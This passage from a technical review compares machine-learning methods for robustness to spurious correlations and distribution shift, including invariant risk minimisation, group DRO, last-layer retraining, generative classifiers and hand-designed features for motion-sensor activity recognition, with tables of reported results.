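### Looking for relationships that hold in every domain

Group DRO protects against new proportions of groups that were present in training, but a new hospital may be unlike any of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is meant for that case. It needs training data from several domains and a label for the domain of each example, but nobody has to name the spurious feature. The aim is to learn features $\Phi(x)$ whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain:

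$$P_d\big(y \mid \Phi(x)\big) = P_{d'}\big(y \mid \Phi(x)\big) \quad \text{for all training domains } d \text{ and } d'.$$

Two photographers might each photograph equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, with the background matching the bird in 95% of one's pictures and 80% of the other's. A water background would then mean a 95% chance of a waterbird in one collection and 80% in the other, so invariant risk minimisation (IRM) should discard the background and keep the bird's shape. If the background matched in 95% of both collections, its relation to the label would be the same in both, and IRM would not penalise a model for using it.

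IRM can also discard useful information. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, analyse features that carry the same information in every domain but on different scales. Suppose two scanners measure the same property of a tissue sample, and one gives readings three times as large as the other. The relation between the raw reading and the diagnosis then differs between scanners, so IRM drops the reading. Their method, DARE, rescales the features within each domain and keeps them. For a new domain, whose scale is unknown, it uses the average of the adjustments from the training domains.

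According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, earlier theoretical analyses of invariant prediction guarantee the right solution only above a certain number of training domains. That number usually grows in proportion to the number of dimensions that vary between domains, and a developer with data from three hospitals may be far below it.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested methods designed for domain generalisation in 2020 with DomainBed, a common set of datasets and procedures. A typical dataset, PACS, shows the same classes of object in several styles, such as photographs and sketches. A model trains on all the styles but one and is tested on the one left out. According to Jeon and colleagues, ordinary training was more robust than these methods when it was carefully implemented and tuned. Some of the gains reported in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparing new methods with a poorly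 tuned baseline.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a typical network is a linear classifier applied to the features that the earlier layers compute. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train the whole network in the ordinary way, then replace this classifier with a new one fitted to the same features. They fit the new classifier on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size, so the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. They call the method deep feature reweighting.

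The method takes its balanced data from the validation set, which the network has not trained on. It keeps every example of the smallest group and randomly cuts the other groups to the same size. It trains a classifier on each of ten such subsets and averages the ten classifiers. A penalty encourages each classifier to give many features zero weight.

The table gives worst-group accuracies from their comparison and the group labels each method used. Just Train Twice uses a first model's mistakes in place of the missing group labels. It trains that model briefly, then gives the examples it got wrong more weight when training a second model.

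| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Subsampling | Training and validation sets | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, for fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

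Last-layer retraining needed no group labels for the training set and roughly matched group DRO. It lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

### Evidence that the core feature is already there

If replacing the last layer fixes the network, the earlier layers must already have learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey.

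| Training pictures | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any images of birds on the unusual background, and it misclassified most such images in the test. But when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained only on images of birds without backgrounds.

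All these networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned useful bird features there. To rule this out as the only explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit on top and a harder picture below. When the digit always agreed with the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new linear classifier on the same features could still identify the lower picture accurately when it was another digit or a piece of clothing. For cars and trucks, it could do so only if the digit disagreed with the label in some of the training examples, though 1% was enough.

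The finding fits the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, described earlier, in which separate neurons represented the core and spurious features. It also affects how to interpret the results of Shah and colleagues. Their networks' answers did not depend on the complex feature, but the networks may still have represented it, because answers show only what the last layer uses. Kirichenko and colleagues summarise a follow-up study by Izmailov and colleagues (2022), which found across several problems that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as group DRO. On this evidence, much of group DRO's benefit comes from a better final classifier.

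Retraining only the last layer has limits. When an object's shape and surface texture point to different classes, a standard ImageNet network classifies by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on pictures with the original textures removed, which raised the figure to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%. The original features contained some information about shape, but learning new features made far more difference.

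### The same test on unseen domains

Rosenfeld and colleagues investigated whether models fail in unseen domains because of poor features or a poor final classifier. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the training domains of several DomainBed datasets, froze its features and fitted a new linear classifier. The data for this classifier included labelled examples from the test domain, which is normally not allowed, but excluded the images used for scoring.

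Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points above the best existing methods. It was usually close to that of a whole network trained with the same forbidden data, although the whole network did about 5 points better on a few domains. Features from a network that had not been fine-tuned on the training domains did not give good results, so the number of features alone does not explain the accuracy.

The experiment shows that a good classifier for the new domain exists, but not how to find it without data from that domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues also compared methods that had no such data. All of them fit a linear classifier to the same frozen features. The table shows each method's accuracy, averaged over the domains of each dataset.

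| Method for the linear classifier | Office-Home | PACS | VLCS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 83.9% | 77.9% | 40.1% |
| IRM | 67.0% | 84.1% | 77.6% | 42.0% |
| Group DRO | 67.3% | 84.1% | 78.1% | 40.2% |
| DARE | 69.2% | 84.9% | 77.7% | 42.4% |

IRM does better here than its reputation, perhaps because fitting a linear classifier is much easier than training a whole network under the same constraint. But even DARE gains at most about 3 points over ordinary training, far less than was possible with labelled data from the test domain. Teney and colleagues found the same problem on Camelyon17, where good classifiers existed on frozen features but identifying them required labels from the test hospital.

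These results weaken one argument for replacing learned features with hand-designed ones, which is that networks fail because they have not learned the right features. Networks that fail have often learned them, and training a new linear classifier takes far less work than designing new features by hand. If hand-designed features beat an ordinary network under distribution shift, they may do so because they give the classifier fewer misleading cues, not because they contain better information. A fair test would also include the same network with a retrained last layer.

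But such retraining needs balanced groups or labelled examples from the new domain. Hand-designed features need neither, so they remain a serious option when those data are unavailable. They may also help when the network has not learned the core feature, as with the car and truck images in which the digit always matched the class.

### Natural and combined shifts

Koh and colleagues' WILDS benchmark collects shifts that occur naturally rather than through pasting or recolouring images. In iWildCam, a model must identify animals in camera-trap photographs, and the test photographs come from cameras in new places. Some species also have far more training photographs than others. The comments in CivilComments mention up to eight attributes, such as gender or religion, and the benchmark scores a model on the worst of 16 overlapping groups. Koh and colleagues found that existing methods did not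 handle these shifts adequately.

In the more recent comparison mentioned earlier, Jeon and colleagues tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, training more than 100,000 models. For 165 of the pairs, they created the shift themselves by selecting pictures to introduce a spurious correlation, make some kinds of picture rare, leave some out altogether, or combine these changes. The other three pairs were iWildCam, Camelyon17 and the satellite images of FMoW, all from WILDS. The table shows average accuracies for models that started from random weights ("scratch") or from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

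| Method | Created shifts, scratch | Created shifts, pretrained | WILDS datasets, scratch | WILDS datasets, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |
| Data augmentation (mean of four methods) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |

IRM was worse than the plain network in every column. Group DRO made little difference on the created shifts. On the WILDS datasets, it was worse without pretraining and somewhat better with it. Data augmentation, which randomly alters training pictures, such as by changing their colours or rotating them, did better than the plain network in three of the four columns. Pretraining raised the plain network's score by 19 points on the created shifts, more than any of these methods did.

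The WILDS figures are less certain because the reported errors are around 2 points for most methods and each figure is an average over only three very different tasks. The methods' success may also have simpler explanations. A pretrained ResNet-50 without any remedy scored 67.8%, and a pretrained vision transformer, another type of image network, scored 70.9%.

Spurious correlations were the hardest of the three created shifts, and adding another shift on top hardly lowered accuracy further. Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others. This is more encouraging than Koh and colleagues' warning that robustness may not carry over, but most of the evidence comes from shifts created within the same few datasets, so it does not show that a method tested on faces will work on tissue slides.

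### Choosing a model without group labels

Developers usually choose a learning rate, a penalty and a stopping point by comparing results on a validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all methods for spurious correlations use group labels at this stage, even when training does not need them. Just Train Twice, for example, trains without group labels but uses them to choose these settings.

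Choosing a training method by average accuracy can reverse the ranking. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, ordinary training had the highest average accuracy on all four benchmarks. On Waterbirds it reached 98.1%, while the remedies with a reported average scored between 90.9% and 94.2%, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would reject all of them.

Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch. They selected all their models without group labels, using accuracy weighted equally across classes on validation data from the same distribution as the training data. The table shows accuracy on the worst group or, for Camelyon17, on the unseen hospital.

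| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Camelyon17 | FMoW | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 50.5% | 78.3% | 27.5% | 53.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9% | 42.1% | 65.8% | 31.8% | 55.6% |
| Class balancing | 31.6% | 68.9% | 78.3% | 26.1% | 58.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% | 90.8% | 35.8% | 61.4% |

Just Train Twice beat ordinary training by 34 points on CelebA in the earlier comparison, but here it did 8 points worse than ordinary training. The lack of pretraining probably explains part of the change, so comparing the two tables does not isolate the effect of model selection. The class balancing results are consistent with the success of last-layer retraining, because balancing the classes leaves the groups within each class unequal in size.

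The method that did best, a generative classifier, works the other way round from an ordinary one. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of the label given the picture, $p(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier learns how probable the whole picture is for each label and chooses

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\ p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

For images, Li and colleagues train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures of a given class. To classify a new picture, they add noise to it, use the model to estimate that noise once for each class, and pick the class whose estimate has the smallest error. For text, they train a small language model that starts from a class marker, and pick the class whose marker makes the text most probable.

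Once an ordinary classifier has learned to use the background, most examples have little further effect on it. A generative classifier models the whole picture, so it has to represent the bird too. On CivilComments, the ordinary classifier's gradients shrank during training, while the generative classifier's did not.

A linear example shows when this should help. Linear discriminant analysis, an old generative method, describes each class by a normal distribution. If the features vary independently within each class, it weights each one in proportion to

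$$\frac{\text{difference between the class means}}{\text{variance within a class}}.$$

Suppose the core feature is the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the spurious feature is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. A generative classifier gives the core feature a weight of $2/0.15^2 \approx 89$ and the spurious one $1.6/0.36 \approx 4.4$. With noise of 0.6, the core weight falls to 5.6, and the spurious feature has almost as much influence. Generative classifiers should therefore help more when the core feature is less noisy. In similar experiments by Li and colleagues, the generative method had better worst-group accuracy than ordinary logistic regression at the lower noise level, but worse average and worst-group accuracy at the higher one.

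The gains on real data were uneven too. The generative classifier beat class balancing by only half a point on CelebA, and its average accuracy on CivilComments was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ordinary training. Its image model had 395 million parameters and the ResNet-50 had 26 million, though larger ordinary networks did not close the performance gap. Li and colleagues also consider that classifying each image this way takes too much computation to be practical at present.

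### When the rare groups are tiny

In medicine, even a small balanced dataset may be hard to get. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested remedies under such conditions, starting from networks that had already learned the shortcut. Most of its datasets had 800 training images, with only 8 from each rare group, and 200 validation images, with only 2 from each rare group.

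Last-layer retraining and group DRO were each run twice, once with true group labels and once with labels inferred using software. The software clusters training images by which parts of each image influenced the network's answer, and a person inspects the clusters. This process gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The table shows the mean of the four group accuracies on those five. Both classes have a rare group in the symmetric versions, but only one does in the asymmetric versions.

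| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last layer, true labels | Last layer, inferred labels | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Coloured squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 77.1% | 76.8% |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5% | 54.0% | 56.3% | 59.6% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 81.0% | 77.0% |
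| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 76.1% | 79.2% | 73.5% |

Last-layer retraining was much less effective than in the original paper, but the test put it at a disadvantage. To give all methods the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images already used in training, although Kirichenko and colleagues recommend images the network has not seen. The networks already classified nearly all of these images correctly, so there was almost no loss left to learn from. The method did well on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network still got some of them wrong. Group DRO may also have been at a disadvantage, because it was applied after ordinary training, which it normally replaces.

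Inferred labels usually reduced the benefit. On Camelyon17, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 75.6% with true labels to 38.6% with inferred ones, below the 42.1% of the uncorrected network. But in two cases in the table, group DRO did better with inferred labels, which Delzer and Bender attribute mainly to unreliable model selection. When a rare group has two validation images, each image changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. If one model classifies 80% of such images correctly and another 60%, and their errors are independent, the better model scores higher on two images only 46% of the time, ties 39% of the time and scores lower 15% of the time.

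The most consistent method in the study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs no group labels. Software alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and an expert judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. This method had the highest mean group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, including 94.5% on the symmetric squares, but did not improve the result on the asymmetric Camelyon17 images. In the study, a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation replaced the expert. The method therefore used information that the other methods lacked, and a hospital would have to pay people to provide it.

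## How could a hand-designed feature protect a model, in principle?

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, people can rule some of them out by limiting the information that the model receives. A bird classifier that receives only measurements of the bird's outline cannot use the water behind it, whatever the training pictures look like. In symbols, the model becomes

$$f(x) = h(\phi(x)),$$

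where people fix the formula $\phi$ in advance and training determines only $h$. If two inputs have the same value of $\phi$, every possible $h$ gives them the same answer.

A hand-designed feature can protect a model by adding knowledge that the training set does not contain. Teney and colleagues argue that larger datasets and networks alone will often not supply this knowledge, and that it tends to be specific to the task. For example, shape is a good cue for naming objects in photographs, but colour or texture may be a better one for traffic signs or for outlining tissue in a medical image.

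### Replacing, selecting and adding inputs

Designing features by hand takes information away from the model. Designers can replace the raw input with quantities computed by a fixed formula, such as the roundness of a cell nucleus. If the input is a table whose columns already have meanings, they can instead keep only some of the columns, such as those that influence the target.

Adding designed features alongside raw or learned ones doesn't remove any of the solutions the network could already find, including those that use the spurious feature. It can help only by changing which solution training reaches. This is plausible because networks tend to learn simple features first, and a ready-made input is about as simple as a feature can be. But the network isn't guaranteed to rely on the designed feature.

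### What the formula has to keep and leave out

A designed feature protects a model under three conditions:

- It keeps enough information about the label to give useful predictions.
- Its relation to the label is the same in training and in use, so that $P^{\text{train}}(y \mid \phi(x)) = P^{\text{test}}(y \mid \phi(x))$.
- It leaves out the spurious feature, along with anything from which a model could reconstruct it.

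These conditions can conflict, as they do when a model uses a phone's accelerometer readings to recognise what the owner is doing. People carry phones at different angles. In *The effectiveness of simple heuristic features in sensor orientation and placement problems* (2024), volunteers put phones in their backpacks in any orientation, and the readings differed in range and pattern even when all the volunteers were running.

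An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes fixed to the phone, which gives a vector $a = (a_x, a_y, a_z)$. Turning the phone multiplies this vector by a rotation matrix $R$, but its length, or magnitude, stays the same:

$$\lVert Ra \rVert^2 = a^\top R^\top R\, a = a^\top a = \lVert a \rVert^2.$$

A classifier that uses only the magnitude therefore gives the same answer at every angle, but it also loses information about posture. When the owner keeps still, the accelerometer registers only gravity, about 9.8 m/s². For a phone in a trouser pocket, the reading might be (0, 9.8, 0) when the owner stands and (0, 0, 9.8) when the owner sits with the thigh level. The magnitude is 9.8 both times, so no classifier can use it to tell the two postures apart. The phone's angle depends on how the owner put it in the pocket, which is irrelevant, and on the owner's posture, which matters.

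Yurtman and Barshan (2017), in *Activity Recognition Invariant to Sensor Orientation with Wearable Motion Sensors*, measured this trade-off on five public datasets with four types of classifier. They rotated each few-second recording by a random amount and compared accuracy on the rotated and original recordings.

| Input to the classifier | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw axes, randomly rotated | 21.2 points |
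| Magnitude only | 13.5 points |
| Nine quantities unaffected by rotation, including the magnitude | 15.5 points |
| Readings along the recording's own principal axes | 7.6 points |

The principal axes are the directions along which the readings vary most. They turn with the phone, so readings expressed along them do not depend on its angle (except for their signs), and all three channels remain. This formula lost much less accuracy than the magnitude, although rotation affects neither. The nine quantities did slightly worse than the magnitude alone, so adding rotation-proof features does not always help. Yurtman and Barshan rotated both the training and test recordings, so their experiment measures how much accuracy is lost when angles vary, not what happens when a phone is carried at an angle absent from training.

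A better formula can recover posture. In *Learning the Orientation of a Loosely-Fixed Wearable IMU Relative to the Body*, Del Rosario, Lovell and Redmond (2019) use the fact that people are upright when they walk. Their method records the phone's orientation during walking and computes the angle between that orientation and the current one. The angle is small when the owner stands and large when the owner sits or lies down, whichever way the phone is placed in the pocket. In one test, they trained a classifier on 20 young adults and applied it to data from 37 older ones, rotated to simulate other ways of carrying the phone. It recognised about 85% of the activities, averaged over activity types. The feature works only after the owner has walked, and if the phone shifts in the pocket, the angle is wrong until the owner walks again.

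### How large a shift has to be

Even a feature that meets all three conditions has a cost if the discarded cue was useful. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, show this with a simulation, which can be reduced to two inputs:

$$y = x + s\,r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$, $r$ and the noise are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $s$ is the strength of the relation between $r$ and the target. It equals 1 in training and may differ in use, while the effect of $x$ never changes.

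With plenty of training data, linear regression on both inputs learns to predict $x + r$. Its error on a new example is $(s - 1)r$ plus the noise, so its mean squared error is $1 + (1 - s)^2$. Regression on $x$ alone learns to predict $x$, and its mean squared error is $1 + s^2$.

| $s$ in use | Error with both inputs | Error with $x$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
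| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (relation reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The restricted model's error minus the full model's is $2s - 1$, so dropping $r$ helps only when $s$ falls below one half. If the relation weakens by a fifth, to $s = 0.8$, the model with both inputs has an error of 1.04 and the restricted one 1.64. Machlanski and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that a small shift may not cancel the advantage of a spurious feature. If the restricted model does worse in a comparison, it may therefore be only because the shift was mild. The discarded feature may also have been stable across the settings tested, as a symptom can be when a model predicts an illness.

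Deleting a column does not fully remove its influence if the remaining columns can partly predict it. The example avoids this by assuming that $x$ carries no information about $r$. If their correlation is instead 0.5, regression on $x$ alone gives $x$ a weight of 1.5, because $x$ partly predicts the missing $r$. If that correlation persists when $s$ becomes −1, the error is 2.75 instead of 2.

### Side effects of removing a feature

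In the linear example, $r$ carried information that $x$ lacked. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that removing a feature can raise the error even when the remaining inputs fully determine the answer. They study linear regression with fewer training examples than inputs, where the error can rise because training has an inductive bias toward the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

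Suppose that the true rule is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and that the spurious feature is $u = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $u = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without $u$, the minimum-norm solution is $2z_1$, which ignores $z_2$. With $u$, it is $z_1 + u$, which equals $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. If $\alpha = 2$, this is the true rule, and removing $u$ makes the model worse. If $\alpha = -2$, the model gives $z_2$ a weight with the wrong sign, and removing $u$ helps. The training example is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether removing $u$ will help.

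Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. In a similar example from the paper, two spurious features each have a weight of 2/3, and dropping one raises the other's weight to 1.

Khani and Liang found related effects in a network that predicted whether a person in a CelebA photograph was wearing lipstick. It trained on 1,000 labelled photographs and also received a label for earrings. Removing the earrings label lowered average accuracy only from 83.5% to 82.5%, but it raised accuracy from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings and no lipstick, and lowered it from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both. When the network had labels for both hair colour and earrings, removing the hair colour label lowered accuracy for people with earrings and no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%.

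Training on unlabelled photographs recovered most of the lost average accuracy. The network with the earrings label first predicted the answers for these photographs, and a second network without that label was then trained on the predictions and the true labels. The second network's accuracy was 83.2% on average and 58.7% for people with only earrings.

### A designed feature beside learned ones

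Boldyrev, Ratnikov and Sheveley (2025), in *Approach to Finding a Robust Deep Learning Model*, tested the addition of designed features on simulated data from a calorimeter, a detector that measures the energy of particles. Each photon leaves a pattern of energy on a grid of 15 by 15 cells, and a small network estimates the photon's total energy or its position. The designed features are standard ones in physics:

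$$E = \sum_i E_i, \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{\sum_i x_i E_i}{\sum_i E_i},$$

where $E_i$ is the energy in cell $i$ and $x_i$ is the cell's position. The researchers fed the energy sum, or the average position in both directions, into a late layer of the network, beside the features it had learned.

For the energy task, the network with the sum needed about 2,000 training examples to give consistent results, compared with 18,000 for the network without it. The two networks had almost the same number of parameters (23,932 and 23,923), so model size cannot explain the difference, but they used different optimisers and learning rates, which could explain some of it. The position task is a fairer comparison because both networks had the same settings, and both needed about 16,000 examples for consistent results. On the simpler of two datasets, the plain network then nearly matched the other network's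 accuracy, but on the harder one it never did.

The researchers conclude that the designed features improved accuracy and sped up learning but did not change robustness. They call a network robust if its error varies little when it is retrained on different examples with different starting weights. They did not test distribution shift, because they retrained every network when they moved from the simpler dataset, where photons arrive at right angles to the detector, to the harder one, where the angle varies.

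When the energy sum was used alone, rescaled to estimate the photon's energy, its error varied less than that of the network with the sum at every training size compared. But the network was more accurate with 24,000 or more examples. One would expect this if a fixed formula makes a model consistent only when it replaces the other inputs.

### A designed feature outside its training range

A formula can meet all three conditions and still fail if a new setting produces values that the model never met in training. Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026), in *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, provide an example. They predict how much of its life an aircraft's air compressor has left, using its surge margin, which measures how far the compressor is from the point where its airflow becomes unstable. The margin shrinks with wear, but it starts at different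 levels in different installations. They therefore computed two features from the margin $M_t$ after $t$ flight hours and the initial margin $M_0$:

$$f_A = \frac{M_t}{t}, \qquad f_B = \frac{M_0 - M_t}{t}.$$

They did not use flight hours directly, because a model could then learn the typical lifespan and subtract the flight hours from it, without considering wear. But $f_A$ also falls as flight hours increase, even if the margin stays the same, so a model could still partly rely on this shortcut.

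To indicate the compressor's stage of life, they added sine and cosine waves of $t$, such as $\sin(2\pi t/T)$. One version used the same period $T$ for every compressor, and the other used each compressor's expected lifespan, which they estimated by extending the early decline of its surge margin in a straight line. The training data came from two compressors on one aircraft, with lifespans of about 6,900 and 6,300 hours. The table gives the average error in flight hours on three other compressors, using the same type of model throughout.

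| Features | Same aircraft, new position (lasted 9,665 h) | New aircraft, same position (6,600 h) | New aircraft and position (11,300 h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_A$ and $f_B$ | 1,342 | 435 | 1,730 |
| With fixed-period waves | 1,530 | 128 | 1,952 |
| With adapted waves | 1,222 | 245 | 1,149 |

The fixed waves greatly reduced the error for the compressor whose lifespan was close to those in training, but increased it for the two that lasted much longer. Zhang and colleagues explain that late in a long life, the waves take combinations of values that never occurred in training. Depending on their period, the waves could also repeat, making an old compressor look like a new one. Adapting the period turns flight hours into a fraction of the expected lifespan, which covers a similar range for every compressor.

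Three test compressors are too few to establish much, but a further test held out each of 18 compressors in turn. Adapting the waves lowered the average error from 1,276 to 426 hours. The error fell for 16 compressors and rose for the other two, whose early decline was too noisy to give a good estimate of lifespan. Errors may be larger in practice, because the researchers converted the model's predicted fraction of life to hours using the true lifespan, which an airline would not know. Every version used hand-designed features, so the study shows that one such feature can do harm, but not whether hand-designed features work better than learned ones.

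### Subject knowledge or fewer parameters?

A model with designed features usually has fewer inputs and parameters than a network that receives raw data. If it performs better under a shift, the reason could be the knowledge in the formulas or simply the smaller size. The reweighted Waterbirds experiment described earlier shows that size alone can matter. A classifier with 90 random features had a much lower worst-group error than the overparameterised ones, although no one had used knowledge of birds to choose those features.

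In the linear example, the two explanations can be separated by comparing models with a single weight each:

| Only input | Error at $s = 1$ | Error at $s = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 2 | 2 |
| $r$ | 2 | 6 |
| $x + r$ | 1 | 5 |

The model that uses only $x$ and the one that uses only $r$ are equally small and equally accurate without a shift, but only the first stays accurate after the reversal. The model that uses $x + r$ is just as small, yet it makes the same predictions as the model with two weights. The protection in this example therefore comes entirely from knowing which input to keep.

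An experiment on real data could also separate the effect of subject knowledge from that of small model size by varying the features and the size independently. Researchers would train a small and a large model on the designed features, and then on an equal number of features chosen without subject knowledge, such as random combinations of the raw inputs. If knowledge provides the protection, models of both sizes should do better under shift with the designed features. If small size provides it, both small models should do better than both large ones, regardless of features. Adding the spurious feature back to the designed ones would show whether the protection came from leaving it out.

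All the models would need the same training examples, equal tuning effort and several random seeds. The strength of the shift should vary, since the better model in the linear example changes at $s = 0.5$. The amount of training data should vary too, because a result from a small dataset might not hold for a large one. In one of Khani and Liang's experiments, with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. Boldyrev and colleagues' position networks already match in size and settings, but the comparison lacks a shift. They could be trained on photons that arrive at right angles and tested, without retraining, on photons that arrive at other angles.

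## Do hand-designed features transfer better on motion-sensor data?

In the most direct comparison on motion-sensor data, classifiers with hand-designed features recognised people's activities better than neural networks when the people or the dataset changed, by about five points on average. This result comes from one research group and from small networks trained from scratch. The large benchmarks published since then don't include hand-designed features, so nobody knows yet whether the lead holds against newer methods.

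### Five datasets and 192 formulas

In *Comparing Handcrafted Features and Deep Neural Representations for Domain Generalization* (2022), Bento, Rebelo and colleagues used five public datasets of accelerometer recordings from 63 volunteers, who wore phones or small sensors on body parts from the ankle to the head. To let a model trained on one dataset run on any other, the researchers resampled every recording to 50 readings a second and kept five activities: walking, running, sitting, standing and using stairs. They then cut the recordings into 43,511 five-second windows.

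The four channels in each window are the accelerometer's three axes and the magnitude of the acceleration, which does not depend on the device's orientation. Three convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters along the signal, received these channels directly. The smallest, CNN-simple, has two convolutional layers. CNN-base is somewhat larger, and the third network is a ResNet adapted to sensor signals.

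The other models received hand-designed features instead of the raw readings. TSFEL, an open-source software library, computed 192 features from each window to summarise its statistics, its course over time and its frequencies. The classifier was either a logistic regression or a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Bento and colleagues chose these two because they resemble the last layers of a deep network, so that the comparison would mostly be between the features.

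### Four distances from the training data

The researchers tested every model in four settings:

1. **Random split.** The test set is a random 30% of each dataset's windows, so windows from the same person can be in both training and test data.
2. **New users.** About 30% of the volunteers in a dataset appear only in the test data.
3. **New dataset, four sources.** The model trains on four datasets and is tested on the fifth.
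4. **New dataset, one source.** The model trains on one dataset and is tested on another, for every possible pair.

The last three settings use the same test windows, from the held-out volunteers, so differences between them come from the training data and not from harder test examples. A survey by Cai, Guo and colleagues (2025), *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition*, calls a change to a new dataset the most challenging kind of shift, because the sensors, the protocol and the surroundings can all change together. It cites accuracy drops of up to 42.4% under such mixed shifts.

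To check that each setting really lies further from the training data than the one before, Bento and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort it takes to turn one set of values into another:

$$W_1(X, Y) = \inf_{\pi \in \Gamma(X,Y)} \int |x - y|\, d\pi(x, y)$$

Here each $\pi$ is a plan for moving the values in $X$ onto those in $Y$. For two sets of single numbers of the same size, the plan with the smallest average step pairs them in order from smallest to largest. Moving 1, 2 and 3 onto 2, 3 and 7 takes steps of 1, 1 and 4, so the distance is their average, 2.

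The scale of this distance depends on the features, so the researchers divided it by the distance between two random samples of the training data:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{W_1(\text{train}_1, \text{test}_1)}{W_1(\text{train}_2, \text{train}_3)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the test data are no further from the training data than parts of the training data are from each other. On the computed features, the average ratio was 1.02 for the random split, 1.42 for new users, 2.27 for four sources and 3.31 for one source. On CNN-base's internal features, it rose from 1.06 to 5.71. Some other distance measures gave a different order of settings on the network's features, and the researchers chose the Wasserstein ratio because it matched the order they expected. The ratio therefore describes the settings well, but it isn't independent evidence for their order.

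### The scores

The table gives F1 scores in percent. An activity's F1 score combines the share of its windows that the model identifies with the share of the model's predictions of that activity that are correct. Each model's score is an average over the datasets and over nine combinations of learning rate and batch size used in training.

| Model | Random split | New users | New dataset, four sources | New dataset, one source | Average of the three shifts |
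|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed features, logistic regression | 90.5 | 87.1 | 71.9 | 51.0 | 70.0 |
| Designed features, small network | 92.9 | 87.1 | 70.1 | 51.5 | 69.6 |
| CNN-simple | 92.1 | 79.7 | 63.7 | 45.2 | 62.9 |
| CNN-base | 92.1 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 48.3 | 65.3 |
| ResNet | 92.5 | 81.2 | 67.2 | 46.6 | 65.0 |
| CNN-base plus designed features | 93.5 | 85.3 | 67.7 | 47.8 | 67.0 |
| ResNet plus designed features | 93.8 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 47.7 | 66.8 |

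On the random split, the small network on designed features scored 92.9, slightly above all three plain convolutional networks. For these five activities, the 192 formulas apparently lost little information that a convolutional network could use. Bento and colleagues report that deep learning leads at first and falls behind as the test data move away from the training data. That is true if the comparison is with logistic regression, which scored lowest on the random split.

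Logistic regression's lead over CNN-base also doesn't keep growing as the shift gets larger. It was 6.3 points on new users, 5.0 points with four source datasets and 2.7 points with one. With one source dataset, both approaches scored around 50, and few people would want to rely on either.

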